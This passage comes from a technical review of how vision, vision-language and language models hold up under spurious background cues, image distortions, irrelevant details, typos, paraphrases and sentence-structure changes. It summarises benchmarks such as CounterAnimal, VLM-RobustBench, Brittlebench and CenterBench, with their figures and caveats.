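LeVLJEPA was the most accurate on all three versions, but it lost about 11 points when the background no longer indicated the right class. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive to background than the other two, because its accuracy fell least from the original photographs to the random backgrounds. That drop includes the effect of pasting, and without that effect the drops for LeVLJEPA and SigLIP are nearly equal.

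All three effects are also within the 6 to 14 points that Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 for networks trained on the full ImageNet, so these results give little sign that captions from the web reduce the use of background. However, these encoders are much weaker than the original CLIP, and the best scored 50.8% on ImageNet without task training. The classifier may also contribute to the effect, because it learned from photographs in which the background was a useful cue. Retraining it on objects against uninformative backgrounds, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with other networks, would show how much of the effect comes from the encoder.

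ImageNet-9 tests for cues that are common in ImageNet, and a model trained on web pictures may have learned different ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore built a test around CLIP's mistakes, CounterAnimal, which they describe in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They sorted photographs of each animal by background, then kept two backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow in one group and on grass in the other.

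Accuracy also fell between the two groups for CLIP models with other architectures and training data, while ImageNet-trained networks lost less. The researchers had selected backgrounds that lowered CLIP's accuracy, just as ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet misclassified. A test built from one kind of model's errors tends to favour the other kind, so the smaller loss doesn't show that ImageNet networks are more robust in general. CounterAnimal does show that CLIP models share spurious cues that the older tests missed. Larger models and cleaner training data reduced the problem.

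### Distortions that are rare on the web

Tests on damaged images have a similar weakness. ImageNet-C was meant to measure how well networks handle types of damage that were not in their training data, but many pictures on the web are blurred or heavily compressed. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar damage.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to avoid this. It is named after LAION, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, and uses six artificial distortions that such a collection is unlikely to contain, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic. Current models had considerable difficulty with these distortions, including GPT-4o and Gemini, two commercial systems that take pictures and text. But people found them hard too, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers, so a low score on LAION-C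 doesn't necessarily mean that a model does worse than a person. On ImageNet-era tests of distorted pictures, people had usually done better than the networks.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Most people now use image models through systems that answer questions about pictures. *From Pixels to Prompts* describes the usual design of these systems as a visual encoder, a language model and a connection between them. The encoder cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and produces a vector for each. The connection converts these vectors into a form the language model can use alongside the words of the question. The language model then writes the answer.

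A system that connects an image encoder to a language model can fail because the encoder loses the relevant detail or because the language model uses it poorly. An encoder's success at zero-shot classification does not guarantee good answers. When Kuhn and colleagues connected their three encoders to small language models, the models using SigLIP answered least accurately, although SigLIP had been the best at zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

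In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured how 49 changes to the picture affect 11 open models. They applied 42 of the changes at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, once each, which makes 133 versions. The models come from four families, InternVL3.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3 (all described in 2025 reports) and Molmo2 (described in January 2026). The main comparison covers the nine models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

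The questions came from MMBench, which mostly covers what is visible in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions in subjects from science to art. Removing the pictures altogether lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so models had less accuracy to lose from a damaged picture on MMMU-Pro. The table shows how many points the nine models lost on average.

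| Change to the picture | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (resizing that fills in pixels by interpolation), strongest | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion (uneven local stretching), strongest | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur, mildest | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |

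Most changes did little harm. Depending on the model, about 64% to 90% of the mildest distortions lowered the MMBench score by at most one point. Even the strongest file compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point on average. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that stretching and resampling do more damage because they disturb the patterns inside each patch, while changes in brightness or compression leave the layout intact. Another possible explanation, in line with the reasoning behind LAION-C, is that compressed pictures are common in the training data and elastically stretched ones are rare.

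Some of the losses from flips and inverted colours may not be errors. The benchmark keeps the original answer for every version of a picture. If a question asks what is on the left, or what colour a car is, mirroring the picture or inverting its colours changes the right answer, and the benchmark marks a model wrong for answering correctly.

The frosted-glass result is also odd, because stronger blur did less harm. For the Qwen models, the average loss was 7.0 points at the mildest setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strongest. The researchers take this as evidence that what looks worse to people isn't always harder for a model. The result may also depend on how they set the three strengths for this type of blur.

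To compare losses on the two collections, Saxena and colleagues divide each loss by what the picture was worth to the model:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy on original pictures} - \text{accuracy on changed pictures}}{\text{accuracy on original pictures} - \text{accuracy without pictures}}$$

By this measure, the strongest upsampling removed 66% of the pictures' value on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro, a similar loss on both. For one small Qwen model on MMMU-Pro, the figure was over 100%, as if the model would have done better without pictures. This may be due to chance, because the original pictures raised this model's accuracy by only 7.1 points, and with 532 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points.

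Larger models were not consistently more robust. The smallest and largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy on 3.8% of the 133 versions, and the middle-sized model did on 5.3%.

### Step-by-step reasoning on damaged pictures

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Saxena and colleagues used Qwen3-VL models with four and eight billion weights to compare direct answers, step-by-step answers requested in the prompt, and answers from separate "Thinking" versions trained to reason at length. The losses are averages over all 133 versions of the pictures.

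| Model | Way of answering | MMBench, original pictures | MMBench, loss | MMMU-Pro, original pictures | MMMU-Pro, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Direct | 88.4% | 1.9 points | 31.5% | −0.5 points |
| 4 billion | Prompted steps | 86.9% | 2.5 points | 32.1% | 1.3 points |
| 4 billion | Thinking version | 89.3% | 1.8 points | 43.5% | 2.5 points |
| 8 billion | Direct | 90.2% | 2.5 points | 35.2% | 0.5 points |
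| 8 billion | Prompted steps | 89.6% | 3.2 points | 42.0% | 3.1 points |
| 8 billion | Thinking version | 91.1% | 3.0 points | 50.0% | 3.8 points |

Reasoning usually made the loss in accuracy larger, but the Thinking models were still the most accurate on damaged pictures. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Thinking model averaged about 46% over the 133 versions, compared with 35% for the model that answered directly. The loss is probably larger partly because a model that extracts more information from a picture can lose more of it when the picture is damaged.

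The advantage of reasoning disappears when the image is damaged severely enough. With the strongest upsampling, the larger Thinking model's score on MMMU-Pro fell 23.1 points to 26.9%, while the direct model's fell 8.9 points to 26.3%. Reasoning could not recover details that the encoder did not pass on.

### Irrelevant details in a clear picture

Reasoning is more of a problem when the picture is clear but contains something irrelevant. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test called Distract-Bench from 506 pictures and questions, many about mathematics, charts and tables. They added a detail to each picture that was true and plausible but irrelevant to the answer. An example would be a chart with an accurate note about something the question doesn't ask. Human experts wrote 100 examples, GPT-5.5 used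 these to propose further edits, and an image generator made them. People then checked every picture and removed those in which the edit was wrong or affected the answer.

The researchers tested ten models. One was Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model with seven billion weights, and five were versions of it that other teams had trained to reason. The other four were the direct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, which each have eight billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.

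| Model | Original pictures | With a distraction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 points |
| Its five reasoning variants | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% | 8.1 to 12.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, direct | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL, Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 points |

On the distracting pictures, all six reasoning models lost more accuracy than the models they came from, and five ended up less accurate. But when the same 506 pictures had ordinary damage such as noise and blur, the reasoning models kept, on average, a slightly larger share of their accuracy than the original models did.

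The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-VL than for Qwen3-VL, where the difference between the two losses corresponds to only about 14 pictures. But the five Qwen2.5-VL comparisons share one base model, so they aren't independent. GPT-5 lost less than GPT-4o, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because the two models differ in many other ways.

Sun and colleagues also checked how often the models mentioned the added detail. Qwen3-VL's Thinking version mentioned it in 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its correct ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 53% and 9%. This fits their explanation that a model treats the detail as evidence and reasons from it. But a model that is already struggling might also describe more of the picture, so the mentions alone don't prove that the detail caused the errors. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, since the added detail was the only intended difference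 between the pictures.

### Missing objects and misleading text

A model may also report an object that isn't there because the scene suggests it. For example, it may say that a photograph of a living room contains a remote control because living rooms usually do. This would be a serious fault in a system that checks buildings for safety equipment. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, studied such errors in 40 open models, using questions of the form "Is there a remote?". They ranked 18 of the models by their errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.15.

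To measure how much a model relies on the scene, they erased an object from a photograph, kept the things that usually appear with it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. A model's reliance $R$ is the difference between its error rates on the two questions. If a share $d$ of the questions in a new setting are misleading in this way, they predict that the model's error there will be

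$$E_{\text{new}} \approx E_{\text{source}} + R\,d$$

where $E_{\text{source}}$ is its error on questions without a misleading cue. A model with a low $E_{\text{source}}$ and a high $R$ is the better choice when $d$ is small and the worse one when $d$ is large. This is the cow and camel problem again, with the misleading share as a variable.

Mohammad and Younis publicly registered their predictions, then tested the formula on new photographs. In these tests, 80% of the questions asked about objects that the scene suggested but that were absent. On two photograph collections, OpenImages and Objects365, the model with the lowest source error was wrong 30.4% of the time, and the model chosen by the formula was wrong 18.8% of the time. On a third, COCO, each was wrong only about 6.5% of the time. The formula had been predicted to do better there too, but nearly every model answered COCO's misleading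 questions correctly, which left little room for improvement.

The size of this fault thus varies greatly between collections. Some of the difference may come from wrong labels, because Objects365 counts an object as absent whenever nobody marked it. Wrong labels can't explain the result on OpenImages, where people had confirmed that the objects were absent.

Text in the picture can be just as misleading. Mohammad and Younis used photographs of objects with a handwritten sticker naming something else, and pictures with pasted sentences denying that a visible object was there. A model's reliance on pasted words predicted how much the real stickers would mislead it, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on nine models not used to design the method. But models that relied heavily on the scene were not generally the ones that relied on text.

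Background now seems to matter less in some tasks. On Waterbirds, where background had misled many ImageNet-trained networks, changing it barely affected the accuracy of the ten models tested. Misleading text in the picture raised the error of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a misleading hint in the question raised that of the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-1.5 seemed to resist labels pasted onto images only because it couldn't read them. Improving a model's ability to read can therefore expose it to a new spurious cue.

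These results come mostly from fairly small open models. Mohammad and Younis tested some models from 2026, Apple's LensVLM-9B and Liquid AI's LFM2.5-VL-3B, but they used the only large commercial system in their study, Claude Opus 5.5, to check labels and did not test it. The most recent commercial model tested in the other two studies is GPT-5. It is still unknown how much the largest models of late 2026 have the same faults.

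Users can't rely on a model's confidence to tell when it has been misled. When text pasted onto a picture said that a visible object was absent, the misled models had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, methods that pick a model by its confidence chose models with error rates over 40 points higher than that of the best one available.

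## Language models on misspelt, reworded and restructured text

A typo changes a few letters, a synonym changes a word, and a switch from active to passive changes the word order, but the right answer usually stays the same. Typos once made some translation systems' output almost useless, and they now lower the best language models' accuracy by a few points. The effect of rewording is harder to measure, because it can leave a model's average accuracy unchanged and still change many of its answers.

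### Typos in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested systems that translate talks from German, French and Czech into English. In one test they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters in place, so that "noise" would become "nosie". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score of Nematus, then one of the best German–English systems, fell from 34.22 to 3.39.

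People can usually read text with scrambled words. A native German speaker easily translated a heavily scrambled sentence about a study from Cambridge. The translation system Nematus copied most of the scrambled German words into its output, and another system wrote English phrases about crude oil and recycling.

Errors people had really made did less damage, partly because they affected fewer words. When Belinkov and Bisk replaced about 40% of the German words with recorded misspellings, Nematus scored 10.68. Google Translate scored 38.7 on correct German and 18.6 on misspelt German. When they ran Google's spell-checker on the misspelt text before translating it, the score rose only to 25.0. In Czech, where a misspelt word often had many possible corrections, the spell-checker made the translations slightly worse.

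Training on misspelt text helped mainly with the kind of error that text contained. The table gives BLEU scores for a French system that represents each word by the average of its letters. Scrambling a word doesn't change this average, so the system has the same score for scrambled and original text.

| Training text | Correct or scrambled text | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
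| Correct text | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| Keyboard typos | 31.88 | 29.75 | 13.16 |
| Real misspellings | 26.94 | 5.30 | 27.49 |
| Both kinds of error | 31.30 | 26.94 | 24.24 |

The same training worked poorly in German, where keyboard typos in the training text cut the score on correct text from 27.53 to 10.04. Averaging letters is a crude way to represent a word. A system that applied convolutional filters to the letters learned to handle several kinds of error when its training text contained a mix of them. Similarly, Karpukhin and colleagues later found that training on a mixture of artificial typos helped with real ones.

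Newer models need much less of this special training. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four systems on the same sentences. OPUS is a set of small models, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB is a larger translation model covering 202 languages. Tower is an open language model with seven billion weights that its developers adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI.

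They misspelt between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the results with COMET, a neural network that judges a translation by comparing it with the original sentence and a human translation. COMET always received the correctly spelt original, so the typos could not confuse the judge. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each system's losses:

$$\text{COMET}_{\text{clean}} - \text{COMET}_{q} \approx k\,q$$

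Here $q$ is the share of words with a typo, and $k$ is the projected loss if every word had one. The table shows $k$ for English-to-French translation.

| System | Score on correct text | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Repeated letter | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
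| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

On correct text the four systems score within about a point of each other, so a developer who tested only on such text would see little reason to prefer one. With a swap in one word out of ten, the line predicts a loss of about seven points for OPUS and less than half a point for GPT-3.5. COMET and BLEU points are not comparable, so these figures can't show exactly how much systems have improved since 2017. But the newer test is not simply easier, because OPUS, a conventional system, still does very badly on it.

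A model's size and the number of languages it handles don't fully explain the improvement. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion weights, lost nearly as much as OPUS on English–French swaps, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion weights did about as well as the 3.3-billion-weight version in the table. Robustness also varied with the input language. GPT-3.5's projected loss from swaps was 20.9 points when it translated from Korean, compared with four to seven points for the other language pairs.

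A user who reads only the translation may not notice that a typo has made it worse. When Peters and Martins added swaps to French text, the quality of NLLB's translations into English fell, but the English was still fluent.

They also report that the models that coped best with artificial typos did better on social media posts. Correcting the spelling before translation helped with artificial typos, though less for the stronger models. It helped less with the social media posts, probably because they contained too few errors to justify the risk of passing wrong corrections to the translator. A tagger in a language pipeline can likewise pass its errors to the parser.

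### What a typo does to the tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. The tokeniser often keeps common words as single tokens and splits rarer words into smaller pieces called subwords. The model receives a learned vector for each token rather than the letters themselves.

A small spelling change can give a language model a very different input. "Relationship" may be one token whose vector reflects thousands of sentences about relationships. The misspelling "relatinioshp" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser might split it into "rel", "atin", "iosh" and "p". The model has learned the vectors for these pieces mostly from other words, and nothing in the input marks them as a misspelling of "relationship".

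Peters and Martins measured this effect by the average number of pieces per word. On English text, wrong-key typos raised the average from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. OPUS's words broke into more pieces, which may explain some of its larger loss. But GPT-3.5 lost the least even though its average rose by 80%, more than for NLLB or Tower. The models must therefore also differ in how well they recover a word from its pieces.

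GPT-4 could restore scrambled sentences even when hardly any of the original tokens were left. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters in every word of recent news sentences, including the first and last letters. One began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", which GPT-4 correctly restored to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". Across 418 sentences, GPT-4 cut the edit distance (the number of single-letter changes needed to turn the scrambled sentence into the original) by over 95%.

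Restoring a sentence is an unusual task, so Cao and colleagues also asked questions whose answers were in the scrambled text. A model can answer some of these from general knowledge or by guessing, so they also measured accuracy with the letters replaced by random ones. They then calculated how much of the original text's gain over that baseline remained after scrambling. GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the gain, and other models of the time kept much less. On mathematics problems with every word of the question scrambled, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

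*Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) later examined how the recovery happens inside a model. The researchers chose long words that the tokeniser kept whole, then scrambled some or all of the letters between the first and the last. They ran both versions through three Llama models with one, three and 70 billion weights. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector for the original word and the vector for the last piece of the scrambled one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

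The vectors were unrelated before the first layer, but their similarity rose from layer to layer. It came close to 1 by the last layer when the researchers had scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, but reached only about 0.5 when they had scrambled all of them. In the largest model, the similarity for the most heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers.

Replacing all the other words in the sentence with underscores hardly changed the similarity between the vectors, so the models were recovering the scrambled word almost entirely from its own letters. Wei and colleagues had expected the rest of the sentence to help, as it helps people who read scrambled text. The result may not hold for short words, because all the test words had at least ten letters. A long word has few plausible alternatives, whereas "form" and "from" can be told apart only by the words around them.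 Similar vectors don't guarantee a right answer, although the models' next-word predictions did become more alike as the vectors did.

### Difficult questions and sensitive ones

Most recent tests use benchmark questions rather than translation. If a model gets a reworded question wrong, the question may be hard for it, or the rewording may have caused the error. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate these possibilities by asking each question in many versions with the same right answer.

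Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that a model gets right, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all $n$ questions. If we score each answer 1 or 0, the variance of the scores divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

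The last term is zero for a question the model gets right in every version or in none, and largest for one it gets right in half the versions. The brittleness score is this term's share of the total. Three imaginary models illustrate the score.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Item difficulty | Prompt sensitivity | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always right on 80% of questions, always wrong on 20% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0% |
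| B: always right on 60%, right half the time on 40% | 80% | 0.060 | 0.100 | 62.5% |
| C: always right on 96%, right half the time on 4% | 98% | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 51% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but only B's answers depend on the wording. Model C's brittleness score is almost as high as B's, although rewording affects a tenth as many questions. The score divides by the total variance, which is small when a model gets nearly everything right, so a high score does not necessarily mean that many answers change.

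Romanou and colleagues' main result is that prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models they tested and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It accounted for over half on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The researchers attribute this to saturation, because many models now answer most of the questions correctly, so their remaining differences depend more on wording. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version of a prompt only once and any answer that changed by chance counts as prompt sensitivity.

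### Current models on typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues used four groups of edits. Word-level edits include typos, split or merged words, extra spaces and missing short words such as "of". Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question. Added context includes emotional phrases or an instruction to adopt a persona. Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the words, the structure or both.

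The table shows the points of accuracy that the most harmful edit in each group cost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
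| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The commercial models were about as sensitive to word-level edits as the open ones, but less sensitive to padding. The smallest model tested lost over 21 points when padding was added, even though padding leaves every letter of the question unchanged.

These are worst cases, and an ordinary typo does less harm. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, a far higher rate than most people's. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about two points. Its average loss across the three most damaging kinds of word-level edit was 2.8 points. Taking the worst edit in each group also makes word-level edits look worse than paraphrases, because there are more word-level edits to choose from.

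GPT-5's users may see a smaller loss than the one measured, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning to limit the cost and describe the results as a lower bound on its performance. For Claude Opus 4.5, writing out the reasoning step by step raised accuracy but only reduced the average loss from word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Both companies have released stronger models since, so these figures don't describe the best models of late 2026.

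Few of the edits changed the right answer by mistake. GPT-5 compared 2,400 original and edited questions, concentrating on the riskiest kinds of edit. It found five in which the edit had removed or changed something essential, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than". Human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

Even small losses can matter when developers compare models. A single edit changed how the six open models ranked on a benchmark in 63% of cases. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by up to about 45 points, far more than either edit did alone.

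### Synonyms cost more than restructured sentences

The paraphrase results suggest that most current models cope well with new wording, but Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models on MMLU and two other benchmarks, changing either the words or the sentence structure but not both. In one version, a Llama model replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a parser found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as active to passive, and the Llama model made the change.

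Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and restructuring the questions lowered it by 1.6. One restructured question ended "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" instead of "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" Such restructuring would have caused problems for a parser trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, but it now has little effect on a language model's average score.

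Two of the models also appear in *Brittlebench*, which allows a direct comparison of the three kinds of edit. The table shows the points lost.

| Model | Worst GPT-4o paraphrase, six benchmarks | Restructured sentences, MMLU | Synonyms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 0.9 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.0 | 2.3 | 8.1 |

Synonyms are the exception, partly because some of them changed the content. An MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his best-known theory. The edited version calls it "Ladder of necessities" and changes another option from "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". Even a student who knew the theory might hesitate over these options. Kostić and colleagues had instructed the Llama model to preserve technical terms, but it did not do so here.

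The researchers' results on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, fit this explanation. They kept the answer's wording unchanged, and synonyms lowered the score by 3.4 points on a measure of word overlap, only slightly more than the 2.7 points lost to restructuring. Part of the large MMLU loss therefore probably comes from damaged answer options and technical terms rather than from brittleness.

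GPT-4o's paraphrases, by contrast, may understate how much rewording harms performance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model tends to standardise the text it rewrites, which could make a question easier, or that models handle text written by other models especially well. A person's rewording might not help the model in these ways. The true effect of an ordinary change of wording probably lies between the two results, and closer to the paraphrase result when the technical terms stay the same.

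GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points from its worst paraphrase is harder to explain. The smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-Nano lost only about two points on MMLU when sentences were restructured. The larger loss therefore doesn't seem to be a general weakness of the GPT-5 family, though the two studies used different edits and settings.

Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Much of this correlation comes from models that were nearly guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. The three that scored below 40% on the original questions lost less than three points. Every model that scored above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, whatever its size. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

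### Sentences where structure decides the answer

A model may perform almost as well on restructured text, on average, without having worked out the grammar, because in most questions the words alone indicate what the writer wants. For example, "chef", "onion" and "chopped" are enough to indicate who did the chopping. A test of grammar needs sentences whose structure gives a different answer from the one the words alone suggest.

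*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduces CenterBench, a test that uses sentences with one clause nested inside another. In "The mouse that the cat chased escaped", a reader who ignored the grammar could guess that the cat did the chasing. The same guess would be wrong for "The cat that the mouse chased escaped". Each further level of nesting adds another clause in the middle, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog bit chased escaped".

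CenterBench has 360 nested sentences, with up to six levels of complexity, and 9,720 questions about them. Each plausible sentence has an implausible partner with the same structure. A model that works from the structure should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on what usually happens should do worse on the implausible sentence, and the gap should grow as the structure becomes harder to follow. An earlier study found that GPT-4 stayed accurate up to three or four levels, but it did not check whether the model used the structure or the plausibility of the events. HANS was similarly designed to test whether models rely on word overlap.

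Sentence structure can also affect how models answer mathematics problems. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, took questions that models had answered wrongly and rephrased them with sentence patterns from questions the models had answered correctly. The models often solved the rephrased versions, so a lack of mathematical ability did not cause those errors. Models also failed more often on questions with a complex structure, as measured by a theory that relates a sentence's difficulty to the distance between words that depend on each other.

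This is good evidence that wording can prevent a model from using an ability it has, but weaker evidence about how often this happens. The rephrased sentences were simpler as well as more familiar, and either difference could have helped. Choosing only questions that a model got wrong also exaggerates the benefit, because a model may get some of them right on a second attempt with any wording.

The same kind of selection explains how these results can be consistent with the small losses from paraphrases. Suppose that a new wording makes a model fail on 5% of the questions it used to get right and succeed on an equal number it used to get wrong. A researcher who looked only at the failures would find that a better wording often fixes them, even though the model's average accuracy would stay the same. The prompt-sensitivity term in *Brittlebench* counts changes in both directions, so it captures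 effects that cancel out in the average.

### Grammatical patterns as clues to the topic

Training can also teach a model to connect the grammar of a request with its topic. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, name, past participle. If most training questions with this template are about geography, the template becomes a clue to the topic, much as grass in a photo is a clue to cows.

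Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn such clues. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence template, which did not name the relation. For example, a fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France."

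They then asked for the same facts in altered sentences, using either the template from training or one for another type of fact. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

| Wording | Template from training | Another topic's template |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training words | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the right parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
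| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

In the paper's most striking example, a model still answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". This was not typical, as the three sizes of OLMo-2 gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time when random words filled the familiar template.

The antonyms are better evidence. They reverse the sentence's meaning but keep its template, and all three models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. Switching to another topic's template lowered accuracy with antonyms to between 41% and 56%, which should not have happened if the models were relying only on learned associations, such as the one between Paris and France, regardless of the surrounding sentence.

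The design also made templates unusually useful to the models. Every sentence expressed only a vague association, so the template was often the best clue to which fact the researchers wanted. A person who had learned from the same sentences might use it too. The experiment therefore shows that language models can learn to link a topic to a grammatical pattern, but it does not show how strongly ordinary training text encourages this.

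Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of tasks for teaching models to follow instructions, which presents each task through a fixed set of templates. On a tweet-sentiment task with synonyms in place of some words, the OLMo-2 model with seven billion weights scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%.

Part of this gap comes from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates. They counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that fails on the exact wording will often fail on a version with synonyms too, even if grammar has nothing to do with it. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained the model on FlanV2. They did not test models trained to reason at length. They also report that a link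 between grammar and topic can affect whether a model refuses a request.

The remedy they propose is more varied sentence structure within each topic, so that no pattern points to a single one.

### Training on several phrasings at once

Users can try to avoid the problem by searching for a phrasing that works well. Years of results show that phrasing affects performance. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports that one team found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. But users have to repeat the search for each new task, and it may not help with individual questions.

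In this master's thesis, which tested four models from two families, a phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in a model's results on single examples came from the combination of phrasing and example, and on some tasks this figure was over 70%. Choosing the phrasing with the best average therefore leaves many examples for which another phrasing would have worked better.

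The alternative is to train the model on several phrasings of each instruction, which is data augmentation for text. Sadrieh found that this raised average accuracy more than any other method in the comparison, but did not reliably make results on single examples more stable.

One possible reason is that ordinary training averages the gradients from the different phrasings, which partly cancel. For 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two phrasings would have changed the weight in opposite directions. Averaging reduced the total size of the changes by about a fifth.

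Sadrieh adapted two methods that others had developed for merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest changes, finds the direction in which most phrasings would change each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three phrasings would change one weight by +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is about 1.3, but Prompt-TIES leaves out the −1 and gets 2.5. Prompt-DARE drops changes at random instead of by size, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then chooses the direction in the same way.

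When training updated all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance on single examples with little loss of overall accuracy. The averaged gradients may therefore have been part of the problem, although the methods may have worked for a different reason.

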